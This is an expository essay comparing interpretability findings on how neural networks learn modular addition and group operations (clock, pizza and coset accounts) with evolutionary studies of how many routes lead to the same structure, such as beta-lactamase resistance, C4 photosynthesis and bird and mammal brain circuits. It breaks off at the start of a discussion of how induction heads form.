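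The second, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores of correct answers:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) ÷ (spread among all pairs).

In the pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends entirely on the difference between the inputs, so q should be close to 0. For a clock, q should be higher. The two networks had q values of 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the networks to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with its largest circle alone and 91.4% with three circles. With one circle, it failed at particular differences between a and b, as expected of the pizza algorithm. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

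They then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to become clocks, and networks with mostly fixed attention tended to become pizzas. The boundary between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become clocks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

These findings apply only to networks that arrange the numbers in nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, so clock and pizza are not the only possible outcomes of training. The researchers left these other networks for later study.

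### One theorem for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two ways of implementing one more abstract algorithm. They modelled it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If n is a product of numbers that share no factors, the theorem lets one work out a remainder modulo n from the remainders modulo those numbers. To add 5 and 9 modulo 12, one can add them modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. The result is 2 both times. The numbers below 12 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so the answer is 2. Mathematicians call sets like these cosets.

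A circle can pick out a coset by putting all its members at the same point. With n = 12, a circle of frequency 4 does this for 2, 5, 8 and 11, and a circle of frequency 3 does it for 2, 6 and 10. If n is prime, every number has its own point on every circle, but a neuron can still respond to a stretch of neighbouring points. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers at those points an approximate coset. Each frequency puts different numbers next to one another, so each rules out different wrong answers, until only the correct answer has a high score.

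The number of frequencies this takes grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer will lead every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a lead of one tenth when the modulus n is 59, and only eight are needed when n is a hundred times larger.

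Their trained networks fitted this well. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies rose roughly with the logarithm of n. In a wide range of networks, the researchers could replace the first-layer neurons with pure waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. The one important exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding either a second layer or trainable embeddings cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

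This account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that two programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that networks may compute the same features with "very different pizza or clock circuits". The name is slightly too strong, because the theorem cannot split up a problem with a prime modulus. In that case, the networks share the use of several frequencies to eliminate wrong answers. This is still a substantial finding, because a network could in principle use only one frequency, or all of them.

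### The disc and the torus

Seven months later, several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

They examined the first layer of neurons after attention and recorded each neuron's total input, before the ReLU, for every pair of numbers. They then grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape of each group's activity. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would fall on the same point, and the points for different answers would form a circle. In both networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the activity instead formed a filled disc, like the one that comes from adding arrows. In principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity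 varies most, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group examined from each network.

A theorem explains where the disc comes from. It assumes that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phases that can differ from neuron to neuron. If the two phases in each neuron are equal, trigonometry gives

N(a, b) = (cos θa + cos θb) × cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) × sin φ.

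The expressions in brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, so the group's activity has only two independent coordinates, however many neurons it contains. These are the coordinates of the pizza's summed arrow. If the phases vary independently, the activity has the four coordinates cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The first two place a on one circle and the other two place b on a second circle, and together the circles form a torus. Neurons of this kind cannot produce the clock's single circle, because that would require products of the two waves.

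In real networks, the phases are rarely exactly equal. If they differ by 10°, in one direction for half of the neurons and in the other direction for the rest, describing the activity exactly takes four coordinates, but more than 99% of its variance still lies in two. The measurements therefore show that the published networks are very close to a disc, but don't rule out small departures from it.

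Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks of four designs. Two were the transformers with fixed and ordinary attention. The third had no attention and added the two embeddings, and the fourth concatenated them (placed them side by side). The concatenating networks learned a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four directions, while the others mostly learned discs. To compare the designs, the researchers found the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. Neurons with equal phases respond most strongly when a = b, and most neurons in both kinds of transformer were near that line. The two transformers' distributions were almost the same.

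Some of this agreement follows from the network architectures. Before the first ReLU, a network without attention can only add a contribution from a to a contribution from b, so if its embeddings are circles, the theorem's assumption holds automatically. Adding the embeddings also forces the phases to be equal. The result for ordinary attention is more informative, since ordinary attention could have multiplied the inputs before the ReLU.

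That result leaves some of the original evidence unexplained. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of inputs and answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Neither of the original measures always separated the two kinds of transformer, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity were far apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this difference "very strong" in a table but describe it as small in the accompanying text. They also report that some neurons in the ordinary transformers had an extra component that depended on a + b, as in a clock. If the disc fully explained the ordinary transformer's behaviour, the transformer should have failed on nearly opposite numbers when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to one circle, but it did not.

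The clock-like neurons might resolve this, because a component with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. Researchers could test this by removing those neurons and checking whether nearly opposite numbers then cause errors. For now, there is strong evidence that most of the first-layer activity has the same shape in both published networks, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm.

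### Is a disc the same as a torus?

Topologists distinguish shapes by their holes. A disc and a torus are each one piece, but a disc has no holes, while a torus has two independent loops and encloses a cavity. By this standard, the concatenating networks learned a different shape from the other networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless treat the two as versions of one structure, because a simple linear projection turns the torus into the disc. It adds the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth:

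(cos θa, sin θa, cos θb, sin θb) → (cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb).

They suggest universality may mean that networks learn either a common shape or a linear projection of it. By the last layer, all four designs produced something close to a circle of answers. The concatenating networks went straight from the torus to the circle, while the others sometimes still had a disc in later layers.

The projection from the torus to the disc cannot be reversed. For n = 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus, but both are at the centre of the disc. Standard similarity measures therefore give mixed results for the ideal shapes. Linear regression predicts the disc from the torus perfectly, with an R² of 1, but predicts the torus from the disc with an R² of only 0.5. Linear CKA, which is the same in both directions, gives 0.71.

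Calling the disc a projection of the torus is also a fairly weak statement by itself. The torus is the product of the two input circles, so any layer that adds a wave in a to a wave in b will be a projection of it. The finding that the phases are nearly equal in both kinds of transformer is more informative about what training does, because the theorem allows other outcomes.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets?

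Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations in which combining any two gives another in the set and each can be undone. Reorderings of five objects form another group. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks handle all such groups by multiplying matrices, and the clock is a special case of this method. Each number a modulo n corresponds to a matrix that rotates the plane by θa, and multiplying the matrices for a and b adds their angles. The network then scores each possible answer c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix that rotates the plane by θa + θb − θc. This trace equals 2 cos(θa + θb − θc).

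In the main example, with five objects, the network learned the "sign" set of matrices by about epoch 250 of training and a four-by-four set by about epoch 50,000. The traces predicted by these two sets accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Only 11% of the variance in the neurons for the four-by-four set corresponded to the product of the two input matrices, but removing that part destroyed the network's performance.

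In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same design but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for "sign", which uses single numbers. Instead, the neurons sorted the reorderings into cosets. One coset, for example, contains the 24 reorderings of five objects that send object 1 to position 5.

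A neuron can test for this coset by addition. When two reorderings act in turn, the first moves object 1 to some position, and the second moves the contents of some position to position 5. The combined reordering moves object 1 to position 5 only if those two positions are the same. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It adds the value from one input to the sign-reversed value from the other, so the total is zero exactly when the positions match. A ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed gives a positive output in those cases. Similar tests for every object and position identify the combined reordering.

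Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation in activity within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the contributions have to cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes each neuron a better test for zero, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account doesn't predict.

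They argued that most of the earlier evidence is equally consistent with the network using cosets. If a network scores an answer by counting the cosets that answer shares with the correct one, the scores will correlate with the matrix traces even though the network never calculates a trace.

The change of description also affects how many circuits are counted. Stander and colleagues found one type of coset circuit, based on the ten symmetries of a pentagon, whose activity matched one set of five-by-five matrices in some runs and the other such set in others. In the matrix description, these would be two circuits, although Stander and colleagues say they behave identically. Some of the variation between seeds that Chughtai and colleagues reported may therefore come from their choice of description. However, describing circuits by cosets isn't always simpler. The group of reorderings of five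 objects has 156 subgroups, each of which can define cosets, but only seven basic sets of matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a connection between the two accounts. In four-dimensional space there are five evenly spaced vectors that the common four-by-four matrices only ever swap among themselves, just as the reorderings swap five objects. They found that networks learn finite sets of vectors like this one. A neuron's response to an input x has the form

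bᵀ ρ(x) a,

where ρ(x) is the matrix for x, b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. The matrix can turn b only into one of the same five vectors, so the response can have only five values, one for each coset. Chughtai and colleagues had therefore correctly identified which matrices shape the neurons' responses, and Stander and colleagues had correctly identified the groups of inputs that a neuron treats alike. The network doesn't need to multiply two matrices to use this structure.

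### When a common description is informative

All networks that answer every sum correctly are the same if we compare only their answers. A memorized table of sums would give those answers too, so this comparison doesn't show how the networks work. A more abstract description captures a real similarity between networks if it rules out networks that could have existed and supports predictions about new ones.

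Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that used it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program has to allow for larger errors and can guarantee less. For reorderings of five objects, the program ran three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain useful guarantees from either of the earlier explanations alone. A low guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, but the combined explanation is less well established for the other 55%. Wu and colleagues call it only "a step towards" unifying the earlier ones.

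Predicting a network's structure before training it is another demanding test. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used the symmetry of the task to calculate which directions the embeddings should use after training. For reorderings of five objects, the smallest sufficient set of directions occupies 16 of the 120 available dimensions. There are exactly two such sets, one for each kind of four-by-four matrix. When they restricted the embeddings to one of these sets from the start, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. The calculation also predicts failures. For example, if the embeddings can record only whether a reordering is odd or even, no network can answer more than one question in 60 correctly.

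This account doesn't determine which of the two smallest sets a network learns, and it also permits larger ones. This is consistent with the variation between seeds that Chughtai and colleagues found. The theory predicts which structures are sufficient, but the one that emerges in a particular run depends on its starting weights and training.

McCracken and colleagues go further and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Their own experiments covered only modular addition, and for permutations they relied on work by Stander and colleagues. The conjecture is testable because it could fail on the many groups that neither team studied. It would be much less testable if researchers could stretch the meaning of "approximate coset" to fit whatever they found.

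Whether a description can omit a difference depends on the question. Predicting how many frequencies a network will use for a modulus of 5,900 doesn't require knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. But that difference is essential for predicting which sums the network will get wrong after losing all but one of its circles, because a pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers and a clock does not.

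## How many routes evolution can take to the same structure

To count the routes evolution can take to a structure, biologists must decide which changes are separate steps, which steps evolution can take, and how similar the end points must be. An invented example with three mutations shows how much these decisions change the count.

### Three mutations and six orders

Suppose three mutations, A, B and C, can occur in a gene in any order. An organism with none of them has a fitness of 1.0, and one with all three has a fitness of 1.5.

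| Order | Fitness at each stage | Does it rise at every step? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | Yes |
| A, C, B | 1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.5 | No |
| B, A, C | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 | No |
| B, C, A | 1.0, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | No |
| C, A, B | 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | No |
| C, B, A | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | Yes |

If each mutation must raise fitness, evolution can follow the orders A-B-C and C-B-A but not the other four. Epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present, blocks those four. B lowers fitness by 0.1 if it comes first, but raises it by 0.1 after A and by 0.5 after both A and C. Biologists call this sign epistasis because the effect changes from harmful to helpful. If epistasis changed only the size of each benefit, evolution could follow all six orders.

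The two open routes need not be equally likely. If A and C have the same chance of spreading first, each route has a probability of one half. If their chances are proportional to their gains in fitness, A is twice as likely as C to spread first, so A-B-C has a probability of two thirds.

The number of possible orders also depends on which steps are allowed. If drift can carry a population through steps that lower fitness by up to 0.1, five of the six orders are possible and only A-C-B is still ruled out.

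Grouping changes into broader categories can reduce the number of distinct routes but never increase it. Suppose A and C each make a protein more active, while B makes it more stable. Both original routes then run "activity, stability, activity" and count as one.

### Five mutations for antibiotic resistance

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) counted the routes evolution could take in a real gene. Some bacteria survive penicillin and related drugs because they make beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drugs down. Five mutations in one version of the gene for this enzyme together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. Four of them each change an amino acid in the enzyme, and the fifth increases how much of the enzyme the cell makes.

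Five mutations can occur in 120 orders. Researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations, put each into *E. coli*, and measured the bacteria's antibiotic resistance. Resistance increased at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders.

The mutation M182T shows why some orders of mutations are inaccessible to evolution. It did not increase resistance by itself, but it increased resistance about 23-fold after another mutation, G238S. G238S helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes it less stable and more likely to clump together. M182T slightly slows the breakdown of the drug but makes the enzyme more stable, which is a great advantage only after G238S has reduced its stability.

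To estimate how often evolution would take each route, Weinreich and colleagues assumed that every mutation either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. If all beneficial mutations were equally likely to spread, four routes would account for half of all outcomes. If mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread, just two would. The researchers thought the true number was probably closer to two.

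They concluded that replaying the evolution of a protein "might be surprisingly repetitive". In their calculation, they left out genes that bacteria acquire from one another, mutations other than the five, and drugs other than cefotaxime. They counted only steps that increased resistance.

Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, relaxed some of these assumptions. If a mutation can disappear and return along the way, there are about 18 billion possible routes, but only 27 of them increase resistance at every step. Allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged opened considerably more routes. Roy still found that evolution towards resistance was highly repeatable, which is possible when a few of the many routes have most of the probability.

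The routes open to evolution can also depend on the choice of drug. According to the review *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance*, experiments on another beta-lactamase, CTX-M, also found few accessible routes, but evolution reached the highest resistance only when the antibiotics cefotaxime and ceftazidime were both present. Tests with one drug may therefore miss routes that are open in hospitals that use two.

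### Other proteins and longer routes

Drug resistance in the malaria parasite follows a similar pattern. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* simulated the evolution of an enzyme involved in resistance and found 83 accessible routes. Evolution was fairly predictable, as the five most common routes accounted for about 80% of the probability and 88% of cases ended at a version of the enzyme with three mutations. Unlike the beta-lactamase landscape, which had a single peak, this one had two other possible end points, a version with two mutations (7%) and one with five (5%).

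Both studies considered only a few chosen mutations. A protein can have any of 20 amino acids at each position, which makes detours possible. For example, a lineage might replace one amino acid with a temporary substitute, acquire a second mutation that helps only alongside the substitute, and then replace the substitute. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined a protein in which four positions could each hold any amino acid, and found that such detours help evolution avoid the obstacles that epistasis creates. In an analysis of only smaller parts of the landscape, a few accessible routes again accounted for most of the probability. The finding by Weinreich and colleagues therefore also holds for direct routes in this protein.

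Much longer routes may also exist. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* searched for a route between two beta-lactamases that differ at 163 positions. Fitness had to stay roughly constant along the route but did not have to rise. Routes that made the changes at random passed through proteins with low predicted fitness, but a guided search found routes that avoided them. ESM2, a neural network trained on protein sequences, predicted the fitness values, and nobody has shown that the intermediate proteins would work in a cell.

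### Different sequences for the same function

Weinreich and colleagues chose one final sequence and counted the ways to reach it. They did not look for other sequences that would do the same job. In *Alternate evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017) looked for such alternatives for a protein that evolved a new function in the distant past.

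Steroid hormone receptors attach to particular DNA sequences and control the activity of genes. By comparing modern receptors, the researchers' laboratory had earlier reconstructed the ancestor of the whole family. This ancestor attached to one DNA sequence, ERE, and one of its descendants came to prefer another, SRE. Three amino acid changes in the part of the protein that touches the DNA switched the preference. But these changes also weakened the protein's hold on DNA, so much that it could no longer activate genes. They worked only together with 11 changes elsewhere in the protein, which strengthened its hold on both sequences. Biologists call such changes permissive, because they do not create the new function but make it possible for other mutations to do so. (Permissive mutations also feature in the best-known case of bacteria evolving to feed on citrate.)

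Starr and colleagues made all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in the part of the receptor that touches the DNA. They put these variants into yeast cells that glowed if the receptor attached to its target. With the 11 permissive changes in place, 828 new variants attached to SRE at least as well as the historical protein and showed no activity on ERE. Some attached to the DNA through different chemical bonds.

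The historical change took three mutations, and 64 other successful variants were also within three mutations of the same ancestor. When the researchers allowed only steps that strengthened attachment to SRE, several alternatives were more likely to evolve than the historical protein. Selection for the new function therefore does not explain why evolution produced that particular sequence.

The starting point strongly affected which sequence would evolve but had little effect on whether the new function would evolve. More than 90% of the variants that attached only to ERE could switch to SRE in three mutations or fewer. Yet most pairs of these starting variants had no successful sequences in common within three mutations.

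Without the 11 historical permissive changes, the number of SRE-specific variants fell by a factor of 20, and more than a quarter of the starting variants had no route to the new function. The ancestor could still reach it, but the shortest route took five mutations and included a different permissive change. So some permissive changes were necessary, but not specifically the 11 that occurred historically.

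These counts come from four positions in one protein and two DNA sequences. In a living lineage, the protein's DNA targets can change too. *Intermolecular epistasis shaped the function and evolution of an ancient transcription factor* varied the protein and its DNA targets together, because the effect of a mutation in one can depend on the sequence of the other. The possible routes could therefore differ when both molecules change rather than the protein alone.

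Laboratory evolution has since given a similar result for other proteins. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, ancestral and modern proteins with the same initial binding abilities readily evolved the abilities the researchers selected for. But the resulting sequences depended strongly on the starting protein, so the new functions were much easier to predict than the mutations that produced them.

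### Reconstructing the evolution of C4 photosynthesis

Routes are harder to study when a structure involves a whole organ. C4 photosynthesis, for example, changes both the anatomy and the chemistry of a leaf. Most plants use the older C3 form, in which the enzyme RuBisCO captures carbon dioxide directly. C4 plants first capture it in the outer cells of the leaf with another enzyme, PEPC. They pass it, as part of a small acid, to the bundle sheath, a layer of cells around the veins, where a third enzyme releases it. RuBisCO works more efficiently at the higher concentration of carbon dioxide there.

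C4 plants vary in the genes and enzymes they use. *Evolutionary Convergence of C4 Photosynthesis* (Khoshravesh, Stata and colleagues, 2020) reports over 65 separate origins of C4 photosynthesis. All C4 plants capture carbon with PEPC, but different lineages have recruited different copies of its gene. To release carbon dioxide in the bundle sheath, most lineages use the enzyme NADP-ME, about a third use NAD-ME, and five mainly use PCK. *Boerhavia* and *Allionia*, which belong to the same family, evolved C4 photosynthesis separately and use different enzymes for this step.

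Williams, Johnston and colleagues (2013), in *Phenotypic landscape inference reveals multiple evolutionary paths to C4 photosynthesis*, tried to work out the order in which C4 traits evolve. They used data from 43 earlier studies on 37 living species, from 18 lineages, that have some of the traits but not all. They scored 16 traits, such as enlarged bundle-sheath cells, closely spaced veins and high PEPC activity, as present or absent. A plant could have any of 65,536 combinations of these traits and could acquire all 16 in about 21 trillion different orders.

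Intermediate species can reveal the order in which traits evolved because each combination of traits rules out some orders. If a species has enlarged bundle-sheath cells but a normal amount of PEPC, its lineage must have acquired the larger cells first, unless it has lost a trait. If another species has extra PEPC but ordinary bundle-sheath cells, no single order can explain both species.

With 16 traits and many gaps in the data, Williams and colleagues needed a statistical method. They adapted a hidden Markov model, which represents a process that moves from state to state with certain probabilities. The route is hidden because researchers observe only a few states along it, in this case the living intermediate species. The method works as follows:

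1. Give every possible step a probability. Each step adds one trait to a combination.
2. Use these probabilities to simulate 20,000 routes from a plant with no C4 traits to a plant with all 16.
3. For each intermediate species, count how often the routes pass through a combination that matches it. An unknown trait matches either score. Multiply the results for all the species to get the likelihood, L, which measures how well the probabilities fit the data.
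4. Change the probabilities slightly and calculate L again. Keep the new probabilities if L has risen. If it has fallen, keep them with probability L(new) ÷ L(old).

The researchers repeated this 200,000 times after a warm-up period. This produced many plausible sets of probabilities rather than a single best one, so the results also show how uncertain the timing of each trait is.

To test the method, the researchers removed 29 known scores, one at a time, and used the model to predict each one. It made firm predictions for 18, and 15 of those were correct. The researchers also measured some previously unknown enzyme levels in *Flaveria*, a genus with many intermediate species, and confirmed several predictions.

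On average, changes in leaf anatomy and in several supporting enzymes came before changes in PEPC and RuBisCO. Williams and colleagues inferred that pressures unrelated to photosynthesis started the process. For example, larger bundle sheaths and denser veins may help a leaf move water during drought. This explanation is less convincing for the supporting enzymes, since nobody knows what early advantage their changes brought.

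Some traits seemed to evolve early in certain lineages and late in others. One was the restriction of glycine decarboxylase, an enzyme that helps plants recycle a by-product of photosynthesis, to the bundle sheath. The model placed this step early in most lineages but not in monocots, the group that includes grasses. The researchers also inferred that plants related to NADP-ME species acquired traits in a different order from those related to NAD-ME species, with notable differences in the timing of closer vein spacing and increased chloroplast numbers.

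### How firm are the four trajectories?

Williams and colleagues summarized their results as four major trajectories. These are averages over groups of species that they chose, not four separate clusters of routes that they discovered, so a different grouping could have given a different number. They divided the species in two ways, into monocots and eudicots (the group that contains most other flowering plants) and by the carbon-releasing enzyme of their C4 relatives. Each division gave two trajectories, and the same species can contribute to one from each. The monocot trajectory depends on only four intermediate species, and the two enzyme groups overlapped considerably.

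The evidence that there was more than one route is stronger, though not overwhelming. An exhaustive search found no single order that fit all the data, but it found several that fit all but one of the trait acquisitions, so a few wrong scores could matter. The researchers had to score continuous measurements, such as enzyme activity, as yes or no, and about half of the scores were missing.

The model adds one trait at a time and never removes one, so it excludes histories in which a lineage lost a trait or gained several at once. In tests with artificial data, it gave traits that evolved together equal probabilities at the same stage, so it can detect linked changes to some extent. It found none among the real traits. The model also assumes that living intermediates resemble the ancestors of C4 plants, but some may have reached a stable arrangement of their own that would never lead to C4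 photosynthesis.

The parts of a plant's C4 system may come from more than one line of descent. *Genome biogeography reveals the intraspecific spread of adaptive mutations* (Olofsson, Bianconi and colleagues, 2016) examines *Alloteropsis semialata*, a grass species that includes C3, C4 and intermediate plants. Some components of its C4 system arose in isolated populations, and later interbreeding brought them together. Some populations also use C4 genes from distantly related grasses, where the genes had already adapted to their C4 role over millions of years. A model that adds one trait at a time to one lineage cannot represent the merging of two partly built systems.

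### Similar brain circuits from different embryonic cells

Species with similar adult structures can also develop them differently as embryos. Mammals, birds and reptiles all process sensory information in the pallium, a region of the forebrain that includes the mammalian neocortex. In all three, some neurons in the pallium receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. They pass the signals to a second set of neurons, which combines them, and a third set sends the result out of the pallium. Some biologists think mammals, birds and reptiles inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. Others think it evolved more than once.

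Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how these circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. To find out when each neuron forms, they injected chick embryos at three ages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, then checked which parts of the circuit contained the label.

The neurons of sensory circuits form in different orders in chicks and mice. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, a part of the brain, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, while in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals within the circuit, but the last ones in the corresponding part of the chick brain do not join the sensory circuit. The excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, come from the embryo's dorsal pallium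 in the mouse neocortex and from the ventral pallium in the chick's ridge. The chick has a second sensory circuit, in the hyperpallium, that forms in yet another order.

Patterns of gene activity in excitatory neurons had mostly diverged between chicks and mice, but those in inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons, were very similar. A second *Science* paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory types were similar in the hippocampal region but had diverged elsewhere in the pallium. A third, listed in the blog post *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025), compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that control gene activity, and found similarities between the cell types of mammals and birds.

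Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison is apt because the wings share inherited bones and the circuits share inherited types of inhibitory neuron.

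### Developmental system drift

An inherited circuit does not always develop in the inherited way, although the argument for separate origins assumes that it does. In 2001 John True and Eric Haag introduced the term "developmental system drift" for when related species keep an inherited structure but come to build it differently. This is roughly the reverse of deep homology, in which inherited genes help to build structures that evolved separately.

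Drift can occur without the structure disappearing. Suppose one chemical signal causes an embryo to form an organ. If a mutation adds a second signal with the same effect, another mutation can then remove the first signal harmlessly. The adults look the same throughout, so selection on the adult organ does not oppose either change.

The nematode worms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* both inherited a vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, from a common ancestor. In both species, it forms when signals from nearby tissue reach cells in the skin. The main signal in *C. elegans* comes from the EGF family of proteins, but *P. pacificus* uses signals from another family, Wnt. If biologists treated different development as proof of separate origin, they would wrongly conclude that the vulva had evolved twice.

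Drift is therefore a possible explanation for the brain circuits as well. The common ancestor might have had the three-stage circuit, and its descendants might have changed when and where its neurons form. The circuits' shared transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity) are compatible with this. But drift would have to explain why the circuits come from different embryonic regions, form in different orders and have largely different excitatory neurons. For the mouse neocortex and the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, separate evolution seems the simpler explanation. However, biologists still disagree about which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes.

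The gecko evidence makes it less likely that these circuits are all homologous or all convergent. The gecko's dorsal circuit develops in the same order as the mouse neocortex, while its ventral circuit develops like the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge. By the researchers' reasoning, the gecko's dorsal circuit may therefore share ancestry with the neocortex. Some of these circuits could be homologous even if the best-known bird and mammal circuits are not.

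### One route or several?

In each of these cases, the routes share some features and differ in others.

| Case | What the routes share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Five mutations in beta-lactamase | Two to four orders take half of the probability | 18 orders are accessible |
| A receptor's switch to a new DNA target | Permissive changes come before the switch | Hundreds of final sequences, and more than one set of permissive changes |
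| C4 photosynthesis | Changes in anatomy mostly come before those in PEPC and RuBisCO | Probably the order of individual traits; certainly the carbon-releasing enzyme |
| Sensory circuits in the chick's ridge and mouse neocortex | Similar types of inhibitory neuron | Embryonic region, order of formation and most excitatory neurons |

A less detailed description can make different routes look the same, so evidence for a single route is strongest when the description is detailed, and evidence for several routes is strongest when it is coarse. Beta-lactamase is good evidence of constraint because evolution favours a few routes even when every mutation is counted separately, at least for the mutations and drug studied. The chick and mouse circuits are good evidence of variety because even the region of the embryo that supplies the neurons differs. C4 photosynthesis is an intermediate case because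 its evolution follows a rough common sequence, but that sequence may not hold once biologists follow all 16 traits.

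## How many routes training can take to the same circuit

Even if fifty training runs all form a circuit by the same sequence of steps, that sequence may not be necessary, because a network that could not follow it might form the circuit in some other way. More runs would only strengthen the evidence that the route is regular. To test whether it is necessary, researchers have to block it and see whether the circuit still forms. Starr and colleagues did something similar when they left out a protein's 11 permissive changes and found a longer route to the same function.

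### The sudden formation of induction heads

The best-studied route leads to the induction heads of language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text:

score = average loss on the 500th token − average loss on the 50th token.

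A more negative score means the model makes better use of earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement in this score came during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models, which are too shallow for the two-layer circuit, did not form induction heads.

Induction heads and better in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token automatically carried some information about the one before it, which a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models could then form induction heads, two-layer models formed them earlier, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. A previous-token head is therefore only one way to supply the information about the preceding token that an induction head needs.

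Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the researchers hypothesized, but did not claim to have shown, that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

Later work supports this timing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, making ten seeds for each of five sizes. The models began to give non-random answers to test questions at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott's previous-token heads began to form at the same point, and the induction heads in the 2022 study formed at about 2.5 billion tokens. Earlier research cited in *PolyPythias* found several other circuits forming in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

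### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a smaller setting. They showed two-layer transformers a sequence of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the same two characters, for which the network had to give the matching label. They assigned labels at random in each sequence, so the network could not memorize which label belonged to which character. It had to find the earlier copy of the character and repeat the label that followed.

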